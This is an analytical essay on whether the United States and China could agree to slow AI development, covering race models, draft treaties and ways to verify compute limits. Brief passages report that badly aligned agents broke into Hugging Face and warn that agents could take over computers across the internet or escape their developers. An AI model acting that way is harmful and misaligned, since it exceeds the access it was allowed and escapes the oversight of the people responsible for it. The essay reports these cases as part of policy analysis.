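The agreement could weaken even earlier. Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of AGI, though they note that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If both governments could foresee when this chance would permanently pass 42%, each would expect the other to accelerate then, and the agreement would unravel backwards from that date. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may help sustain such an agreement.

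If AGI is far off, the profits from ordinary AI matter most. Stable cooperation is then possible as long as the two states earn more when both develop AI steadily than when both race. It isn't obvious that they would, because a race wastes money on duplicated effort but also brings useful products to market sooner.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) studies cheating on a full pause. In its example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each state, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If the other state discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only the value of the race. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying. (The RAND payoffs with c at 10 require 58%, which is 100% minus the 42% limit.) The 32% requirement is low, but detection at that rate would provide little protection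 if deterrence failed, because a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

The time available to detect a secret programme also shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. At first, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with the paused leader. Two years into the pause, it needs less than six. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would be impossible from the start.

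Gan's dates rest on made-up national payoffs, as the paper acknowledges, so month 19 is too uncertain to plan a treaty around. The general trend is more reliable: a pause in training that lets chips pile up becomes harder to police each year, even if neither side's models have improved. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts about 19 months if compute doubles every six months, but only 11 if it doubles every three. A treaty that also slowed the growth of compute should therefore last longer.

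### What if the states can stop?

The RAND model gives the two states no option to stop, and one of them is certain to build AGI. If both keep to the baseline, they avoid the harm from haste entirely. The model can therefore compare careful and hasty development, but it can't show whether a halt would be better than either.

It also makes the two states identical, including in their estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that Washington puts c at 30 and Beijing at 10. Beijing will accelerate whatever Washington does. Washington, if it knows this, will accelerate too, although it would gladly have kept an agreement. Inspectors can't fix this. Beijing would have to change its mind about the danger, or the agreement would have to make cheating less rewarding.

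Another assumption is that two hasty projects are no more dangerous than one. If the harm were 10 when one state accelerates but 40 when both do, a state facing a racing rival would get 20 by racing and 26 by holding back. The game would then be chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. A state might announce a crash programme early, hoping to frighten its rival into restraint. Abraham and colleagues list greater harm when both accelerate as a possible extension, but they consider chicken unrealistic under their original assumptions.

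In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing companies, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each competitor can choose any speed from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more advanced competitor gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, restraint can't last. If it is moderate, the two may either race or keep pace with safety research, as in a coordination game. If it is high, an endless race is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

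Secrecy also makes restraint harder here. If safety research advances at half of full speed, a competitor that races unseen for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed progress before the other can react. When the risk is moderate, restraint can survive only if competitors can't hide their progress for too long, but when the risk is high enough, it can survive any delay in detection because racing ahead would be too dangerous even for an undetected competitor.

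Real rivals are also unequal, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard. Each can race or pause temporarily to make its AI safe. If a side races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Even after a pause, one side eventually wins. The researchers set the value of a safe win at 1 and ask how bad a catastrophe must be, on that scale, for pausing to make sense.

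Under their formulas, two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty will both race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other's choice. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

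A leader with an 88% chance of winning the contest when both sides make the same choice will pause, whatever the laggard does, once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4. The laggard will join the pause only above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". So the country that is behind may be harder to persuade. That result depends on the leader keeping its advantage through the pause. A compute cap that idled mostly American chips would be a much worse deal for Washington than the pause in this model.

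Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving towards the conditions for a pause, because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a serious danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These are good evidence that concern is growing, but they do not show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as winning the race would be good.

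### Cutting corners and sabotage

The models so far mostly treat safety as a choice between a few speeds. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, lets competing teams choose any level of safety. Each team has a random level of ability. Its score is its ability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner kept 70% of full safety, the chance of disaster is 30%. The teams' "enmity" ranges from zero, when they don't care who wins, to one, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

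Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when ability can vary as much as safety:

| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these examples more competitors make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, teams take fewer risks when they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has an added reason to cut corners.

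The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn about each other's ability, but they have no agreement to comply with, so the result is not an argument against verification. It is a good reason to design inspections that show whether a state is complying while revealing as little as possible about how close it is to a breakthrough. It also suggests that seeing each other's progress will not by itself make rivals calmer.

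States can also sabotage the other side's programme, an option that none of these models includes. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. The rivalry gets worse when the model adds "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Repeating the game also makes it worse, whereas repetition can restore cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Governments therefore can't rely on long experience with each other to produce restraint. If sabotage is as tempting as Root finds, a treaty that limits the pace of development may also need a promise not to sabotage each other's data centres.

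## What agreements have been proposed?

The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a complete draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They believe companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is reason enough to stop. They don't expect governments to sign the treaty soon. Other proposals would require less: a halt that governments prepare now and start later, a clear line between military and civilian AI, or a slower pace at the leading companies.

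### A treaty to halt development

The United States and China would lead the treaty as the first two members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore have to bring almost every other country into the treaty or keep it from building advanced AI. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

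The main limits apply to training and to chips:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site | Banned |
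| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of the chips |

A limit of 10²⁴ operations is very low. At half their peak speed, the chips in Memphis would reach it in about fifteen minutes, and those at Horinger in about three and a half hours. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times as many operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Today the treaty would forbid every new frontier model and many weaker ones. Companies couldn't avoid this by improving their old models, because the treaty caps further training at a tenth of the main limit.

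The chip limit, sixteen H100s, is also low. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. By comparison, the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 760. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen because that many chips would take a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep larger clusters only at sites that inspectors monitor. The treaty text gives each country 120 days to find and declare all of these clusters, while the timetable in an appendix allows two years for the smallest. The appendix is more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

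Medium-sized training runs would be legal, but a university, for example, would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only approved techniques. A Chinese inspector could veto an American run. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ operations. Its head could also tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, so lowering a cap wouldn't require a new negotiation each time training became more efficient. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both founders agreed to keep it.

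Scher and colleagues think that limits on computation would fail without limits on research. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and someone with sixteen chips could then train it unobserved in two years. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, training spread across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited parts of this research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a method that helps a drug-discovery model learn from less data may also help a general model.

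Countries would have a strong commercial reason to join. Members could keep their chips under supervision and buy more, and under the draft these purchases would be approved by default. Sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members would be refused by default. Members would also need permission to sell non-members ordinary advanced chips, defined broadly enough to include the processors in phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too.

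The two founders would make different sacrifices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. China could buy American chips much more easily, but the research restrictions might stop it from learning to make equally good ones, and it would need Washington's consent to import chip-making equipment. In return, each country would get some assurance that the other was not building superintelligence.

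The treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. Development would then resume in a single project under global monitoring. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, and both founders would have to agree to any amendment. Either could therefore prolong the halt after the other thought it safe to resume development.

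A country could also leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do that. In practice, the rule might give the other members a year's warning and a legal reason to act.

### Enforcement by force

Root's model suggests that a treaty on AI might need to ban sabotage, but the MIRI draft permits it as a last resort. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed or there was no time for them, a member could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy a data centre. It would need "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, but not permission from the Council, which reviews such actions only afterwards. The target could be a member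 or a country that had never signed.

Enforcing the treaty could start the war it is meant to prevent. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but that promise would not bind non-members, and a member secretly building superintelligence might break it, having already broken a more important one. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb, faced sanctions, which they concede did not stop it.

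A dispute between the founders would be the most dangerous case. Because the Council needs consensus, Beijing could block a finding that China had broken the treaty, and Washington could do the same for the United States. The accuser could then only impose its own sanctions or attack. The treaty would also make an attack easier, because it gathers chips at declared sites, partly so that other countries can disable them if necessary. At present, each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, according to the RAND researcher who studied such strikes.

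Scher and colleagues reply that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and that written rules can keep the use of force narrow. An attacker would have to announce its purpose and its conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory or try to change the target's government. An unrestrained race could also lead to attacks, as Katzke and Futerman argue, and no such rules would limit them. If both governments believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, the treaty would probably be the less dangerous option. But if only one believed it, the other would see the right to attack as a pretext.

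### Can governments get there in stages?

Scher and colleagues outline a possible route to the treaty in six stages. First, the American and Chinese leaders jointly declare that they renounce certain uses of AI, including the first use of AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. In the second stage, the two countries open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems every year, and notify each other of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test inspection methods, and the full treaty takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages are to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then to build it.

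The existing promise about nuclear weapons and the new incident channel would fit in the first two stages. Both governments can take such steps without accepting a halt as the goal, so the early stages are plausible but give little reason to expect the later ones.

A slow start also conflicts with Scher and colleagues' own case for urgency. They warn that governments that wait until dangerous models exist will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025, they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. But a year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If he is right,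 a treaty that stopped training but left today's best models running would also have to keep those models from doing forbidden research.

### An off switch for AI

Governments could instead prepare for a halt without committing to one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two of the MIRI researchers, proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor frontier AI and stop it on demand. Barnett and Scher hope governments would eventually use it to impose a worldwide halt until developers could justify confidence that further progress was safe.

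This would require less of governments at first, because the runs in Memphis and Horinger could continue until somebody used the switch. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the danger of losing control should want the ability to stop AI in an emergency, and that the same ability would help against terrorism. They don't specify penalties for violators. Their paper is a research agenda of about 400 questions, many about how to design the switch and enforce a halt.

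Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other scenarios. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep progress slow by threatening to wreck each other's projects, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. They rate the risks as follows:

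| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The researchers assigned these ratings by judgment rather than with a model. The halt does best overall, but on misuse it only ties with the national project, which would also keep dangerous AI away from most people. The halt's low rating for war risk is hard to accept without qualification, because the treaty that two of its supporters later helped write allows military strikes. The rating makes sense if nearly every country accepts the halt, but much less sense if the leading powers have to impose it.

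Even a broad coalition may not stop chip smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At half their peak speed, 100,000 of these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty, in about four months. A secret project could also catch up faster the later it started, as in Gan's model of a pause. And an Off Switch gives advance notice, so a government that expected others to use it would have good reason to hide chips beforehand.

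However, waiting could make leaks worse. Scher and colleagues point out that AI hardware becomes harder to trace as it spreads, and that governments may start to build secret data centres once they recognise what is at stake. This is a good reason to start tracking chips early, even among governments that disagree about a halt. Early tracking would still leave open who decides to use the switch, which would be useless to a coalition that could not agree on what counts as an emergency.

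### A cartel to separate military from civilian AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think agreements to limit AI itself are bound to fail. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they compare AI with nuclear power. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments can tolerate inspections. But the same AI may serve both a country's businesses and its armed forces. To check how a government uses it, inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans that would expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

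One proposal is an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI look different from civilian AI. Weapons might have to use separate hardware, run on isolated networks, or carry safety features and technical watermarks that civilian products lack. Companies could still train any model they liked, but if the Pentagon put one into a drone, the drone would need the agreed distinguishing features.

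Long-range rockets show how such a difference can arise. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. They later moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, so an observer could tell them apart. Neither country did this for arms control. Vaynman and Volpe want governments to make similar choices deliberately, because AI is otherwise likely to erase the visible differences. A self-steering cargo ship, for example, could carry missiles and still look like any other cargo ship.

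Governments that joined would get a clearer view of each other's forces and could still agree to limit particular weapons later. Companies could charge government customers higher prices, stay in valuable markets and get help with the cost of compliance. The penalty for a company is exclusion, which could be a serious threat to a firm that sells to several governments but much less of one to an army that builds its own systems. A watermark can show that a system is military, but an army could leave it off, so its absence does not prove that a system is civilian.

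The cartel would also leave the most dangerous research unrestricted. A purely commercial project might produce a general model that could disable a rival's nuclear forces or escape from its developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company, OpenAI. Vaynman and Volpe's proposal is more convincing if, as they assume, the leading powers will reach major advances at about the same time and no country will be sure enough of its lead to try to overturn the existing order. Hidden weapons would then be a bigger worry than a sudden decisive advantage, but the cartel would still do almost nothing about loss of control.

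### Pacing the frontier

In 2026 the leaders of some AI companies began to call for slower progress. Amodei gives two reasons in his September essay. The first is that self-reinforcing progress in AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the incident, could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

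He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models are strong enough to be worth studying closely.

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

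- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because agreements between competitors can be legally difficult.
- The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

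Only the last of these steps is a restraint agreement between rival powers. Training would continue, so the runs in Memphis and Horinger could still happen, perhaps later and with more testing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The second essay proposes American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law could punish American companies that violate it. Until it passes, a company that breaks its promise mainly risks embarrassment, although evaluators inside the company would make the breach easier to notice.

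A slowdown would give the companies time for safety work, and they would not lose business if their competitors slowed down too. That may be why other industry leaders welcomed the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed pacing, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would protect the public from some misuse, but it would do little to reassure Beijing, because the companies would still have the abilities they withheld.

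Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the industry so that competitors adopt its safety practices, and he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy safety practices he considers woefully inadequate.

The bigger weakness of voluntary pacing is that it does not bind rivals. If the best Chinese models are six and a half months behind, and American companies slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue as before, the American lead would be gone in thirteen months. That is within the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The lead might last somewhat longer in practice, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy.

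Amodei proposes keeping China from catching up. He supports restricting its access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This might make a slower pace safer for the United States, but it gives China little reason to join, because Beijing would have to limit its own development while Washington continued to deny it chips. The MIRI draft, by contrast, offers China easier access to chips in return for a much stricter limit.

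The first official reactions were negative on both sides. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese response dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. American companies can still slow down together without Beijing, which could reduce the risk of an accident in their own laboratories. But the longer they slowed down, the more they would depend on chip controls to protect their lead.

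## Could each side tell whether the other was cheating?

Amodei would extend a slowdown to China only as far as each side can verify the other's compliance. Some limits are harder to verify than others. To verify the cap in the example of Memphis and Horinger, which forbids training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, Washington would need to know where China's AI chips are, whether China has undeclared chips, and what the declared ones are computing. Beijing would need to know the same about the United States.

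*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job in much the same way and compares eight proposals for doing it. (A GPU is the type of chip most developers use for AI.) The proposals focus mostly on monitoring declared chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which hold AI chips, but the most advanced chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

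Inspectors at the factories could record each new chip and follow it to its data centre, and a shared registry could list each chip's owner and location. This would catch a government that diverted new chips to a secret site. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a registry could be running in less than a year. China would have to open its own chip factories to inspection too, because Huawei doesn't rely on Nvidia.

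The registry would miss chips that companies bought before it began. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If these were all H100s running at half their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in twelve days. Sales records, financial intelligence and spies could help find some of the chips the registry would miss.

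Chips could also report their own locations. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and estimate its distance from how long it took to reply. The chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, but a government that extracted the key could have another chip answer from the approved location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method is two to four years away. They doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a major power that possesses the chips.

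### Looking for hidden data centres

A government that hides chips still has to power and cool them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs of this fade as a cluster gets smaller. The last two columns of the table below show how long each cluster, running at half its peak speed, would need to exceed the 10²⁷ cap or the far lower limit in the MIRI draft.

| Hidden cluster | Power | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
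|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | A site that is difficult to conceal | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusual for so small a building | 3 years | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 32 years | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | 320 years | 4 months |

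Satellites that reliably find clusters of 10,000 chips would be good enough for the higher cap, because a smaller cluster would need more than three years to exceed it, but they would be nearly useless for the lower cap.

The estimate that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts comes from a single public analysis. Its image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in the sample and missed every one below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

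Electricity records could also help identify a hidden AI cluster, which draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and a cheating government could order utilities not to share their records. China's less efficient chips would make its hidden sites somewhat easier to find because they use more power. At the ratio of power to computing in Horinger, a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s would draw about 21 megawatts.

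Satellite searches need no new technology and no permission from the other side. But they can't show what a data centre is doing, and often can't distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

### Inspecting declared sites

At the declared sites, inspectors would count the chips and check the serial numbers of a random sample. They would install cameras and watch the gates to stop anyone from moving chips in or out. The START treaty on nuclear weapons had rules for this kind of continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could begin counting chips within a year and set up joint control of the gates within two.

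Counting the chips on site would catch an operator at Horinger who declared 81,000 H100-equivalents and then moved a quarter of them to a warehouse, but not one who left every chip in place and started a forbidden run overnight. Inspectors could prevent such a run by having the chips switched off and confirming that they drew no power, but that would make the site useless to its owner.

Access is a bigger obstacle to detecting cheating than technology is. Chinese officials would have to walk through the Memphis data centre, where several companies do confidential work, and American officials would need the same access in Inner Mongolia.

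### What are the declared chips computing?

An operator could keep a log of every job and show that the jobs account for nearly all the time its chips were available. The larger the site, the smaller the unexplained share would have to be. If inspectors couldn't explain a tenth of the computing at Memphis, that tenth could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about three and a half months. A tenth of the computing at Horinger would take almost four years. An imprecise check would therefore give the United States much more room to cheat than it would give China.

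Logs can also be false. Inspectors could rerun random pieces of a declared job and compare the results, but an operator might be able to fake results it never computed, and catching this would take further tests. The reruns would also require computing that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a guarded room. The inspecting state would supply and run the computers inside, while the inspected state would control the outer room and check what information left.

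Measuring devices outside the chips might avoid some of these problems. According to measurements in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, but they become much more useful if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

Taps on the cables between chips would reveal more, but the most thorough versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The taps would record a digital fingerprint of all the data that passed through, and inspectors could later demand the matching data and check it in a confidential facility. This is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the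 results of a forbidden job, even if the taps can't prevent the job itself. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

The AI chips themselves would provide the clearest evidence, by signing a certificate for each job they ran. But current chips are probably too easy to hack. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in related Intel and AMD technology in 2024. A government that owns the chips, and perhaps made them, would have far better opportunities to hack them. Replacing just four million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion.

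A separate secure processor, sealed into a tamper-proof box with the AI chip, could do the checking instead. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They estimated that versions built into new AI chips were three to five years away.

Cryptographers are also working on proofs that a training run happened as declared. *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as computationally intensive and difficult to use at scale. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record of training that anyone could check with little computation and that would reveal little private information. The proposal assumes, however, that the developer can't tamper with the software that produces the record, which is a strong assumption when the developer is a government.

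If governments needed something soon, Scher and Thiergart would consider the cruder method of limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. A site might be allowed to connect 128 chips to each other, but the links between groups would have to be very slow. Each group could still answer customers' text questions, but the groups couldn't share updates fast enough to train a large model together. A single group of H100s would need about 250 years to perform 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. The limits would hamper services that handle video, and a training method that needs less communication might get around them.

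### People who might talk

A secret training project needs researchers, chip suppliers, electricians and people to maintain the cooling. Any of them might report it, or contradict a colleague in an interview. Such reports and interviews could expose any of the violations described so far, including one at a site that no satellite has found.

Governments already know how to run whistleblower programmes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that an AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to silence employees. Scher and colleagues expect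 whistleblowers to come forward because governments would probably sign a strict treaty only if many people already feared AI.

No one knows how well this would work. A small, loyal team could stay silent, and an employee in China who reported a secret state project might face much worse than dismissal. Interviews are no more certain. Scher lists lie detectors as an option but concedes that scientists haven't shown them to be reliable for screening. Human sources would be most useful for telling inspectors where to look. They might also make a government hesitate to start a secret project that needed thousands of people.

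### Is research harder to check than training?

Scher examines how governments might verify the MIRI draft's limits on research and lists 28 mechanisms, some of them far from ready.

The main difficulty is that research can need very few chips. Scher cites a study of the improvements behind two important models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these improvements with less computing capacity than eight H100s, the number in a single standard server. Scher knows of no method that could find all such machines. Even under the sixteen-chip limit in the MIRI draft, they would be legal and mostly unmonitored.

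There are some reasons to think the problem is manageable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to find out which are worth pursuing. Several of the most important improvements also have different benefits at different scales. The number of people who could advance the frontier is probably in the tens of thousands. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, mainly because law-abiding companies and investors would leave. This is speculative, and the remaining effort might include the best-funded secret projects.

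At known AI companies, inspectors could work on site, as the US nuclear regulator's inspectors have done at every American nuclear power station since 1978. AI tools could search company code for forbidden methods and report only the violations, which would protect some trade secrets. But someone would have to check that the tools had access to all the code and that nobody had tricked them. For secret projects, governments would rely on spies, whistleblowers, searches and sting operations.

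The task would change again if AI systems that do AI research became common. These systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people, especially if they run on ordinary computers. But governments could monitor them more closely than human employees without raising the same legal and moral objections. A small model that could do useful AI research without supervision would be a serious problem, because inspectors couldn't interview or track every copy.

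A ban on research would be much harder to verify than a high cap on training. Governments might slow research considerably, but they couldn't be confident that it had stopped.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Better instruments won't help if a government refuses to let inspectors use them. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains an advantage in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the difficulty of meeting both conditions is the main reason rival states build weapons freely even when both would gain from a limit.

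Their model begins with an agreement that has no inspections. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the agreement can hold only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival's intelligence detects a round that fails. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most one could offer the other for complying. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. If, for illustration, λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1, then deterring cheating would require at least a 17% chance of detecting a failed attempt.

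If a state can't reliably detect cheating on its own, inspections can help. But inspectors may also learn where a base is weakest or how much ammunition it holds, which makes an attack more attractive to the state that sent them and may lead that state to break the agreement itself. In the worst cases, any inspections thorough enough to prevent cheating would also reveal too much to be safe.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three settings. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to accept a broad arms limit without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which their spies could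 count. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each could monitor from outside.

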